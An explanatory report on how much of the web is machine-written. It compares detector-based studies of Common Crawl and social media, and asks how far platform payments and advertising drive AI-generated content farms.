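Facebook paid creators for reactions to their posts. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who earned a "performance bonus" from AI-generated images, using methods they learned from YouTube videos and guides sold on Telegram.

One of the YouTube tutors, Gyan Abhishek, claims in Hindi that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes, though this is not a published rate. He estimates that one example picture, of an emaciated old man being eaten by insects, would earn $100 for its 700 likes, although at his stated rate it would earn $70. Abhishek recommends such images because Indian audiences are "very emotional" and will like, comment on and share them. Another page he shows has 113,000 followers and posts AI-generated pictures of houses shaped like roosters and giraffes. He says most of its visitors come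 from abroad, mainly from the United States, where advertisers pay more per view.

A text corpus would include little of this beyond captions and comments, but two of the incentives also apply to writing. Payment by reaction favours posts that provoke a strong response, and higher advertising prices in rich countries encourage people elsewhere to produce for American readers. Writers need English to reach those readers, and a language model can write it for people who barely speak it. The Mississippi man with the invented Facebook posts is using text in the way Abhishek taught people to use pictures.

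Facebook has since acted mainly against copying. In July 2025 it introduced stronger measures against unoriginal content, according to PPC Land. Newly generated pictures and stories are not copies, so these measures cover them only if Facebook defines originality more broadly. Facebook also requires users to disclose realistic AI-generated media and can penalise those who repeatedly fail to. But *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which collected the published rules of 40 social media platforms in the spring of 2025, found no Facebook rule that restricted payment for AI content as such. The Mississippi man's account, from 2026, suggests that AI-generated posts could still earn good money after the July measures.

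### Medium's paywall

Medium, a site for essays and articles, pays authors through its Partner Program for stories they place behind a paywall. Earnings depend on how long paying members spend reading a story, so a misleading headline earns little, as with Amazon's payment by pages read. But reading time doesn't distinguish a machine-written story that holds readers from a human one. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research that found a sharp rise in AI-generated posts on Medium after ChatGPT's release.

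Medium stopped paying for machine-written text but still allowed people to publish it. Gao and colleagues quote its policy as "Medium is for human storytelling, not AI-generated writing". Writers may not put AI-generated writing behind the paywall, even if they disclose it, but they may use AI to check grammar, help with an outline or verify facts. Medium also keeps fully AI-generated stories out of its recommendations, which removes much of their audience.

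To enforce this, Medium runs detection software and has people review whatever the software flags. Readers can report machine-written stories behind the paywall through a form. An author who breaks the rule can lose their place in the Partner Program, with no right of appeal.

A rule against paying for machine-written text can weaken the incentive to write it without keeping it out of a training corpus. Someone who wants to advertise a product or attract links can still post machine-written stories on Medium for free. The ban could even make such text easier to collect, because a crawler with access to the site can read an open story in full but may get only the opening of a paywalled one.

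### How common such rules are

Medium's policy is unusual. Gao and colleagues used a program to collect 2,518 web pages from 40 platforms, including terms of service, help pages and company blogs. Two researchers checked the pages for passages about AI-generated content and found explicit rules on it at 27 platforms. Of these, 25 applied their existing bans on things like fraud and impersonation to AI-generated content, and 18 had rules or practices for labelling it.

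Only six of the platforms restricted payment for AI-generated content: DeviantArt, Medium, Patreon, Pixiv, Reddit and SoundCloud. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit banned earning money from it altogether. DeviantArt let people sell it if they labelled it, and SoundCloud accepted AI-generated music only if it was made with its partner companies' tools. Pixiv and DeviantArt are mainly art sites, so few of the six rules affect large amounts of writing. X, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok were not among the six.

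The survey covers what platforms published between April and June 2025, and Gao and colleagues note that a platform's practices may differ from what it publishes. X's exclusion of content made by "automated means" came a year later and might now put X on the list, depending on how X interprets the phrase. YouTube allows AI-generated videos under set rules but refuses to pay some of the people who make them (McClure, 2026, *YouTube Explains Its AI Slop Policy*).

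Only two of the six, Medium and SoundCloud, described how they find content that breaks their payment rules. Nine platforms in the survey told users that they look for digital signatures, which many image, audio and video generators attach to their files. Text is harder to check because words pasted from a chatbot carry no such signature, so a platform has to judge the writing itself. Gao and colleagues consider this kind of detection unreliable and suggest that this is why Medium relies heavily on showing AI-generated text to fewer people instead of trying to find and remove all of it.

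None of the six platforms offered an appeal to authors who lost payment under these rules. Wu and colleagues assume a free appeal in their model of labelling rules. Without one, a human author who is wrongly flagged loses income, and the risk is greatest for those whose style resembles a chatbot's. X's new scheme does allow appeals against rejected applications and removal.

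## How much of the web is machine-written?

Estimates published in 2026 range from 10% of English web pages to half of all new English articles. Much of the difference comes from whether researchers counted every page in an archive or only the new ones, single pages or whole websites, and English or all languages. For training data, the most useful figure is the machine-written share of pages in Common Crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at about 24% in August 2026. All these estimates rely on detectors, which make mistakes.

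### How detectors work

One kind of detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Pangram built its open detector, Open Pangram, by taking an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters and training it further on human texts and on texts that language models had written or edited. The detector gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). *EditLens* (2025), the paper behind the method, treats the score as a measure of how much a model contributed, so a text that a chatbot only polished should score somewhere in between. Users choose the score at which a text counts as machine-written. A lower threshold catches more machine-written text but wrongly flags more human writing. For its commercial detector, Pangram aims to make a false alarm one fifth as likely as a miss.

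Binoculars, a detector of another kind, needs no labelled examples. It builds on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, which tends to be low for machine-written text. Perplexity alone is a poor guide because a page on an obscure subject is hard to predict whoever wrote it. Binoculars therefore uses two closely related models. It measures how surprising the actual words are to the first model, and divides that by how surprising the second model's predictions at the same points in the text are to the first. The divisor estimates how much surprise the subject alone would produce. A low ratio means that the author kept choosing more predictable words than the subject required, as language models tend to do. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) uses a ratio of 0.902 as the cut-off in one of its tests on single pages.

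Text that Binoculars' models memorised in training also looks predictable, which is why He and Govindan's false alarms included htmlbible.com, a site that hosts the Bible. Open Pangram's false alarms cluster on particular domains, and Visokay and colleagues suspect that it reacts to website templates. Very short texts are even harder to classify. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors and found that Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of ten words or fewer.

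The two detectors also give different results on text of mixed authorship. Visokay and colleagues tried both detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with current language models. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. The choice of detector therefore partly determines what counts as machine-written.

### Correcting for a detector's errors

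Two numbers describe how a detector errs. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and the sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly flags. If a share θ of all pages is machine-written, the detector flags

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

of them. Solving for θ gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

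Visokay and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 4.5% for Open Pangram on English-only web pages, and a sensitivity of 72% on RAID, a public collection of test texts. If a detector with these rates flags 200 of 1,000 pages, the true machine-written share is (0.200 − 0.045) / (0.720 − 0.045), or about 23%. The detector catches about 165 of the 230 machine-written pages and misses 65. It also wrongly flags about 35 of the 770 human-written pages. The missed pages and false flags partly cancel out, so the raw 20% is close to the true share. If the detector flagged only 50 of 1,000 pages, however, the true share would be about 0.7%, and about 45 of the 50 flags would be false.

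The correction is much less stable in languages other than English. Pangram's *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B* lists English as Open Pangram's only language, and the detector caught 36% of the machine-written texts in a test collection of other languages. If the false-positive rate in those languages is 1%, a flagged share of 7% means a true share of 17%, and each further point of flagged pages adds almost three points to the estimate.

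The formula's accuracy depends on the error rates used in it. The false positive rate is easier to measure, because almost nothing on the web was machine-written before 2022, so nearly every flag on an older page must be false. Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages and 28.5% of old bilingual ones. As a check, they ran Pangram's newest commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

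Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large sample of web pages known to be machine-written. Researchers use test collections instead, and Open Pangram's sensitivity to English text ranges from 66% to 100% across them. It does best on texts from the collection Pangram trained it on, so Visokay and colleagues left those out. Including them would have raised the measured sensitivity to about 90% and lowered the result in the example above from 23% to 18%.

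### The share of pages in Common Crawl

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They kept pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored those containing English. A statistical model then did roughly what the formula does, separately for pages that differ in language, length, type of domain and links. It also weighted the results to match the whole archive.

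The corrected share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It reached 23.6% in August 2026. The share includes both pages that a model generated and pages that a model only edited, so it does not measure how many pages have no human author.

English pages account for much of the total. In August 2026 the machine-written share was 32.8% among pages only in English and 17.0% among pages with no English. The second figure is uncertain because of the low sensitivity in other languages, and it ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% when the researchers varied their model. English pages had the higher share in every version.

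Machine-written text is also less common on well-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six groups by PageRank, which scores a domain higher when many high-scoring domains link to it. The highest-ranked group, about 900 domains including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, had machine-written text on 11.6% of its pages. The share was 27.5% in the lowest-ranked group, which holds 90% of all domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explain almost none of this gap. The two lowest-ranked groups hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. Someone who browses by following links will therefore see less machine-written text than the average across pages suggests.

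The model gives a narrow range for August 2026, from 22.9% to 24.4%, but that range doesn't include uncertainty about the model's assumptions. If the detector flags more pages every year, either machine-written text is spreading or false positives are becoming more common, and the flags alone can't show which. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, every reasonable variant of their model gave between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version in which the error rates never changed gave 27.7%, but it fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift from one snapshot to the next, and the final figure fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Machine-written text has clearly spread, but its level is less certain than the narrow range suggests.

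The 24% also leaves out most paid posting on social media. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login or on sites that block it, and the 500-character minimum excludes most single posts. A long page of comments can meet the minimum, but the detector scores it as one document.

### Why two studies of the same archive disagree

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research institute, also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). They drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots, and the detector flagged 10% of the pages from the July 2026 snapshot. The closest comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues is the 32.8% for English-only pages a month later.

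Part of the gap comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little or no main text, such as login forms and navigation pages. These make up about 42% of the archive, and Bestvater and colleagues kept them. A page that is mostly buttons and links gives a detector little text to flag, so keeping these pages lowers the average.

The two teams also gave the detector different text. The Pew Research Center used Common Crawl's ready-made text version, which Penedo and colleagues had found to contain too much leftover menu text. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text themselves. Since Pangram trained the detector on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, a long menu could fill much of the detector's input and cause it to miss a machine-written article.

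The studies also used different thresholds. The Pew Research Center counted any page that scored 0.2 or more, because this gave results close to those of Pangram 3.3, a commercial version. At that threshold, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of old English-only pages in the other study. Pangram acknowledged in *EditLens Accepted Into ICLR 2026* that the open model has a higher false-positive rate.

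Finally, Bestvater and colleagues reported the raw share of flagged pages. The formula turns their 10% into about 13%, assuming a false-positive rate of 1% and, for want of a better figure, the other study's sensitivity of 72%. If all of those pages are among the 58% of the archive with enough main text, about 22% of such pages would be machine-written. That would explain half of the gap. Menu text and thresholds may explain the rest, but confirming this would require running both procedures on the same pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they had kept every page and skipped the text extraction. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, although all of it lies above 10%.

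People who build training sets also extract the main text and discard pages with little of it, so the higher figure is probably closer to the share they encounter. The two studies agree more closely on where machine-written text appears. In early 2026 Bestvater and colleagues found it on 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages. The other study found it on 29.5% and 14.6%, which is also a ratio of about two to one. Both found much less on .edu and .gov pages.

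### New pages and new articles

A snapshot of the web contains many pages older than ChatGPT, and the share of machine-written pages is much higher when only recent pages are counted. In the July 2026 sample, about 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of machine writing. However, only 10% to 15% of pages have such a date in their code, and the Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random selection.

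Judging by the center's numbers, dated pages seem to contain more machine-written text than undated pages of the same age. If the detector flagged 35% of all pages newer than ChatGPT and 1% of all older ones, an overall share of 10% would mean that only about a quarter of the snapshot is newer than ChatGPT. That looks low for a snapshot taken more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. If more of the snapshot is newer, the detector must be flagging a smaller share of the new pages that are undated. Publication dates are more common on blog posts and news items, which people often write with a chatbot, than on pages such as a shop's opening hours.

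Dolezal and colleagues measured new pages in a different archive, the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. They drew 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025 and dropped pages that weren't in English or had no paragraph of at least 100 words. They then took the oldest saved copy of each page and ran its longest paragraph through a commercial Pangram detector. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of the pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Those pages were also more alike in meaning and more positive in tone.

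The figure is not corrected for detector errors, but correcting it would probably change little, because the detector made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words in the researchers' tests. The selection of pages matters more. Some pages may be older than the date on which the archive first saved them, which would make the share too low. Requiring a long paragraph raises the share, since Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on 30% of long pages and 15% of short ones. The two figures of 35% therefore agree partly by luck. One covers everything dated since November 2022 that was still online in July 2026, and the other covers pages that were new to an archive in mid-2025.

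The highest estimate comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it describes its method in detail. It took 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and with a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran three commercial detectors on them and averaged the results. An article counts as machine-written if most of its text is, so light editing should not matter.

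By this measure, 36% of new articles were machine-written a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite tested the detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and 6,000 generated by three recent models. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of the old articles and on average missed less than 2% of the generated ones. Correcting for these errors changes the 49.9% figure by only 0.3 points. However, Graphite did not test the detectors on generated drafts that a person had reworked. The estimate also covers only articles with a publication date, which are a minority of what is on the web.

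Four of the five studies depend on detectors from Pangram, which gave three of them free or subsidised access. Two of them state that the company had no say in the work. A bigger concern is that detectors from one company can miss the same texts, so agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than if each had used its own detector. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught.

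### Sites that are mostly machine-written

He and Govindan instead used Binoculars to estimate how many websites are mostly machine-written. Judging sites instead of single pages helps reduce false positives, because a detector that is often wrong about single pages can still be right about a site if it checks enough of its pages. Even a low false positive rate matters when most sites are human-written. If 5% of sites are machine-written, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, about one in six flagged sites is a mistake.

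Their method first discards pages that are too short or too repetitive to judge, using the quality rules from Dolma, an open training corpus. It then scores 15 of the site's remaining pages with Binoculars and records the scores below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the pages fall. A simple classifier uses these nine numbers to label the site as human-written or machine-written. They trained and tested it with 10,000 sites from 2014 as human examples. For machine-written examples, they had eight language models replace the main text of every page on 1,172 old sites. In nine trials out of ten, the method wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the machine-written ones. With a single page per site, it missed about 15%. It rarely flagged sites where a model had only polished human text, so it counts a narrower category than most of the page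 studies.

Among 117,069 English sites from Common Crawl snapshots since 2020, 7.3% were mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0% for sites that Common Crawl first saved in the second half of 2022 and 25.0% for those from the first half of 2025. It dropped to 20.9% for early 2026, though that figure is based on only 2,839 sites. Most of the flagged sites have a clear financial purpose.

Counting sites gives a different answer from counting pages, because a site with 20,000 posts counts the same as one with 15. Machine-written sites also grow faster. Among sites that appeared in Bing's search results, He and Govindan found that the typical machine-written site had 2.3 times as many new addresses archived after ChatGPT's release as before, compared with 0.7 times for other sites. But the requirement of 15 usable pages excludes many small sites, where machine-written pages are most common.

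Sites can also change over time. He and Govindan looked at 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and on 14% of them the later pages scored clearly more machine-like. When they shuffled the dates at random, only 1% of sites showed such a difference. One site began each new car-maintenance guide with a stray marker of the kind chatbots put around web code.

| Study | Pages or sites counted | Detector | Machine-written share | Corrected for errors |
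|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | 24% (English only: 33%) | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | 35% | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% | No |
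| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Three commercial detectors | 50% | No |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | Binoculars | 21% | No |

### A flat share of new articles and a rising share of pages

Graphite reports that growth stopped in early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues report that it sped up at about the same time. Both can be right, because one measures what people add to the web and the other measures everything that is there. If a fraction r of pages is replaced each year, N is the machine-written share of the new pages and S is the share of all pages, then S changes each year by

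r × (N − S)

As long as the machine-written share is higher among new pages than among existing ones, the overall share keeps rising, even if the share among new pages stays the same. Suppose that 16% of pages are machine-written, which is roughly what the growth rates of Visokay and colleagues imply for English pages in January 2025. If a quarter of pages are replaced every year and half of the new ones are machine-written, the overall share rises to 24.5% after one year and 31% after two. It would then approach 50% in smaller and smaller steps.

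The shrinking steps don't fit the data so well. The share among English-only pages rose by 6.7 points a year before January 2025 and by 10.8 points a year afterwards. This may be partly because new articles had not yet reached 50% in the earlier period, so each year's additions contained less machine-written text, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Site owners may also be rewriting old pages, or people who write other kinds of pages, such as product and service descriptions, may have started using language models later than article writers did. A rise in false alarms would produce the same pattern.

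### Text from the newest models

Detectors can also fall behind the models. In 2025, He and Govindan tested their method on sites made with Wix's AI website builder, and it detected nearly all of them. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the researchers generated 67 new sites with it, and the method detected none. The typical Binoculars ratio had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, which is in the human range.

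They then made seven test sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The method missed every site written by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and the three OpenAI models in the test (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), and 86% of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It missed between none and 29% of the sites by MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The best of the other open detectors they tried missed 43% of the new Wix sites. The samples are small, but the pattern is clear enough that He and Govindan treat all their counts as lower bounds. They suspect that the apparent fall from 25.0% to 20.9% reflects site owners switching to newer models.

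The same weakness probably explains why, in the latest snapshots of the largest study, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, although it had caught between 34% and 73% of the machine-written texts in test collections. The tests on the 2026 models suggest that Binoculars now misses most machine-written pages, rather than that many of Open Pangram's flags are false. The Pew Research Center's findings also support this explanation. Pew ran 62,370 of its pages through the commercial Pangram 3.3, which flags very few pages from before ChatGPT, and found a similar rise over time. The estimate of 24% therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

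Little is known about how well Open Pangram detects text from the newest models. The machine-written texts in its training data came from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and RAID consists largely of text from 2023. Open Pangram scored an encouraging 94% on texts that people wrote with current models, but those were essays and scientific texts, not web pages. If it misses more text with each new generation of models, the 24% figure is too low and the true growth is faster than 8.1 points a year.

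Commercial detectors do better for now. He and Govindan tested Pangram's detector on 660 pages from the new Wix sites and 660 old human-written pages, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. Using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. It also needs regular updates. In May 2026 Pangram admitted that the detector had been misclassifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released a new version to reduce these errors.

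## How much of that text is due to payment?

A machine-written page is due to payment if nobody would have published it without payment. To test this directly, a platform could pay a random half of its users, and researchers could count the machine-written posts from each half. The existing evidence is weaker. Two studies of what people posted after payment began best isolate the effect of money, but neither checks whether a language model wrote the posts. A comparison of websites identifies machine-written text, but can only show which kinds of income tend to go with it. Comparisons between social media platforms are the weakest evidence, because the platforms differ in many ways besides payment.

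### What people post when payment begins

Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach corrections to other people's posts. On May 7, 2025 it began paying 5 to 50 yuan (about $0.70 to $7) for corrections that passed its review. In *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the 90 days before the change with the 90 days after. They projected what would have happened without payment, using a statistical model fitted to the earlier period, including its upward trend and weekly rhythm.

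Users posted 77 corrections a day, about 140% more than the 32 the model projected, with a 90% interval from 85% to 220%. If the projection is right, payment accounts for 58% of the corrections in those three months. The number of active contributors was 71% above the projection, and they each wrote about 40% more than projected on average.

The quality of the corrections did not measurably change. A small language model scored each one for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and the average score of 3.52 out of 5 matched the projection. But each correction drew far fewer likes, comments and reposts than projected (about 77% less on the study's logarithmic measure), and the number of corrections that Weibo displayed next to the original posts did not clearly increase.

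Weibo's rules probably helped keep quality up. Reviewers check each correction for accuracy, only the first approved correction on a post earns money, and an account can be paid for at most three a day. A content farm paid by the view faces no such limits, so the finding about quality may not apply to it.

The study also has no comparison group, so the projection would not account for anything else that changed in May 2025. It covers only part of the activity. Before the change, Lin and colleagues found 17 corrections a day, whereas Weibo's announcement put the total at about 200. They collected public posts with the feature's hashtag and similar markers, so some of the rise could come from contributors using those markers more often.

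The results from Farcaster, a smaller network similar to X, are more mixed. Its users can receive cryptocurrency tokens as tips from other users or as rewards that a formula calculates from their activity. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) matched people who had just received their first reward of a given kind with similar users who had not, and compared how each group's activity changed between the four weeks before the reward and the four weeks after.

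Formula-based rewards in DEGEN, a token with a fluctuating price, led to more posts. DEGEN tips had a smaller effect, and Farcaster's own weekly payments in USDC, a token worth one dollar, had no significant effect on posting. Yang and colleagues measured quality by the likes and reposts that users received. Likes rose only after DEGEN tips and USDC payments. Reposts didn't rise after any kind of tip and fell after formula-based rewards.

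Among people who received DEGEN rewards, those who received more also increased their posting more. Yang and colleagues report about 13 extra posts a week per reward, but their equation uses the logarithm of the number of rewards. If it is the natural logarithm, the result means about nine extra posts a week each time the number of rewards doubles.

Some of Farcaster's reward schemes pay people for being active, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Someone who is about to post more is also more likely to get a reward, and matching users on their past activity can't fully remove that problem. The researchers also adjusted for what users did after the reward, which can hide part of a real effect or create a false one. Likes and reposts are a poor measure of quality because they depend heavily on how many people see a post.

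The extra posts in both studies could be human-written. One Weibo contributor said that a correction takes at least three to five times as long as an ordinary post, which suggests manual work, though other users complained about low-effort and copied corrections. To find out, researchers would need to run a detector on posts from before and after payment began, and on posts by similar unpaid users. They could try this on Farcaster, where posts are public, although many are probably too short for a detector. They would need to report the number of machine-written posts as well as their share, because payment could increase human-written and machine-written posts by the same proportion and leave the share unchanged.

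### How machine-written websites make money

In their study estimating how many websites are mostly machine-written, He and Govindan also looked at how such sites earn money. They examined up to three pages on each of 10,070 mostly machine-written sites and 13,851 others. They searched for advertisements and for affiliate links, which earn a commission when a visitor buys something, and had a language model sort the sites by purpose. In their Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the others.

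Most of the machine-written sites (53%, by He and Govindan's counts) offer their own services, goods or software, so they are not examples of paid posting. Many belong to businesses such as plumbers and clinics, and have contact details and an appointment form. A plumber who publishes twenty chatbot-written pages about blocked drains hopes to find customers and isn't paid for page views.

The gap between 79.6% and 59.9% is also largely because few personal and organisational sites are machine-written. Such sites make up 2% of the machine-written group and 20% of the other. Without them, the two groups are similar. Of the remaining sites, 54% of the machine-written ones and 53% of the others sell something of their own, and 40% and 37% are editorial or affiliate sites. Among sites that appeared in Bing's results for how-to questions, financial incentives were about equally common in both groups.

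Advertising that pays by the view or click appears on only a minority of the machine-written sites. Google's AdSense was on 16.9% of them and 12.1% of the others, and Ezoic, another network that is easy to join, was on 2.4% and 0.9%. Four advertising companies that are more selective or use more advanced methods to raise revenue were less common on machine-written sites (3.7%) than on the others (6.3%). Machine-written sites were also less likely to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%). These differences fit a strategy of earning a little from each passing visitor instead of building a regular readership.

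Some sites almost certainly exist to earn advertising money. He and Govindan found 18 machine-written sites that share one AdSense account, so the same person or company receives the money from all of them. Each site covers a narrow subject and attributes every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites have between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, and more than 290,000 in total. One of them has 16,000 articles about eggs and similar subjects, which is hard to explain except as a way to collect advertising money. PPC Land mentions another network, of more than 200 domains, that used language models to produce clickbait for as little as $2.25 an article. At $1 per thousand views, an article with that cost would need 2,250 views to break even.

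Other networks earn money without advertisements. A group of 32 nearly identical machine-written sites publishes general articles on subjects such as jewellery and science. None has advertisements or affiliate links, but all link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to rank higher in search results. The money depends on the links, so the articles only have to make the sites look normal to a search engine.

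Such arrangements are easy to miss. He and Govindan found no advertisements or affiliate links on 1,506 of the 2,933 machine-written editorial sites. Some of these seem to be hobby projects, new sites or abandoned ones. But one of their examples, the gemstone site stongle.com, belongs to the group of 32 that links into SAPE. Other sites may show advertisements only on pages the researchers didn't check, or only after a visitor accepts cookies.

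### What the platform comparison shows

Early measurements of social media seemed to suggest that payment mattered a great deal. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked Medium, Quora and Reddit with a detector they had trained on social media posts. According to PromptLayer's summary, *Is AI taking over social media*, the machine-written share on Medium and Quora rose from 2% to nearly 40% after December 2022, while Reddit's stayed lower. He and Govindan report that *Machines in the crowd?*, by La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, also found only slow growth on Reddit. Medium pays authors for reading time and most people on Reddit write for free, so one would expect this difference if payment drove machine writing.

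Data from 2026 that include LinkedIn don't fit that explanation. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) analysed 1,002,627 posts from five platforms. Spero is the chief executive of Pangram, whose browser extension checks posts of more than 50 words as users scroll past them. The data came from users who had agreed to share their results. LinkedIn had the highest machine-written share for both short and long posts, although it has no general scheme that pays by the post or view.

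*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports results from a similar extension by GPTZero, a rival detector company. The extension scanned 43 million posts between February and October 2026, but the shares below cover only July to October. The Pangram shares by post length come from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* and count only fully AI-generated posts.

| Platform | What the platform pays for | Pangram, 50–250 words (The Decoder) | Pangram, over 250 words (The Decoder) | GPTZero, feed posts (Cui) |
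|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | No general scheme | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | Reading time, but not AI-generated writing | 28% | 31% | – |
| Facebook | Performance of posts | – | – | 25% |
| X | Impressions | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Substack | Nothing by the view; readers subscribe to writers | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | Some contributions, but not AI-generated ones | 3% | 13% | about 5% |

Pangram's published figures are slightly inconsistent. Spero reports that LinkedIn supplied a third of the scanned posts and 62% of the flagged ones, and that the detector flagged 13.8% of all posts. That would mean it flagged about 26% of LinkedIn posts, which is lower than the published share for either short or long LinkedIn posts. The figures would be consistent if LinkedIn supplied somewhat less than a third of the posts. The discrepancy is too small to change LinkedIn's first-place ranking.

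Both companies sell detectors and benefit when people worry about machine-written text. Pangram also has business ties to Substack, one of the platforms it measured. Its July 9 report gave Substack the lowest share for long posts, and the two companies announced a partnership twelve days later, according to Washenko's *Substack is adding an AI detection feature* (2026). A venture capital firm raised $9 million for Pangram that month, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future*. None of this shows that the results are biased, and GPTZero also puts LinkedIn first. But the GPTZero shares in the table don't cover Substack, so they can't confirm its low ranking.

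People who install an AI detector also differ from typical users. Spero told 404 Media that the results are probably a "lower bound", because these people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI content. That is plausible, but they may be more interested in technology, which could raise the results because Sun and colleagues found especially high shares of AI text on that subject. Both samples also miss most posts that hardly anyone sees, which matters if payment produces a lot of them.

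The results do show that a platform can have a high machine-written share without paying by the post or view. A LinkedIn post can bring its author clients or a job, and for years LinkedIn's post editor included an AI writing tool. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports that the share there rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July in GPTZero's data, although LinkedIn had announced in May that it would discourage machine-written posts.

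The results don't rule out an effect of payment. LinkedIn's machine-written share might be higher if it paid authors, and X's might be lower if it didn't. The share also depends on the kind of post. Only 4.4% of the Reddit items in Pangram's data were machine-written, largely because 72% of the scanned items were replies, and people wrote nearly all of those themselves. Among Reddit posts that start a discussion, the share was 11.6%, slightly more than the 10.0% that Spero gives for X. Reddit's many replies could therefore account for most of the apparent difference between Reddit and X, which pays for impressions.

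Medium doesn't pay for AI-generated writing, but Pangram still flagged about 30% of its posts. That figure is also hard to interpret because a detector can't identify which authors are breaking the rule to collect money.

Following one platform through a change in payment would be more informative. GPTZero's data cover the weeks before and after September 7, when X closed its revenue-sharing scheme, so the company could compare weekly shares on X with those on LinkedIn, where payment didn't change. That comparison would only show the effect of switching to a stricter scheme, since X still pays for impressions. Neither extension's data can be used to measure the effect of X's January ban on apps that paid people to post, because both began collecting later.

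### How much payment could explain

Only the website data allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a fraction A of the mostly machine-written sites exist only because of AdSense, and that the rest carry AdSense as often as other sites do. Then

A + (1 − A) × 0.121 = 0.169

which gives A = 5.5%. Including Ezoic and the four more selective companies, and assuming that no site uses more than one of them, gives just under 5%. This is probably too low, because advertising also pays for many handwritten sites. The calculation counts only the extra advertising on machine-written sites, so it leaves out any site that advertising would have paid for in either form.

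At the other extreme, every machine-written site with one of these advertising systems might exist only because of the money. Those sites make up 23% of machine-written sites, or somewhat more if the researchers missed advertisements on others. Advertising paid by the view or click therefore plausibly explains between 5% and 25% of mostly machine-written websites. The lower end assumes that advertising causes the difference between the two groups. The true figure could be lower if people who run advertising sites simply tend to like chatbots.

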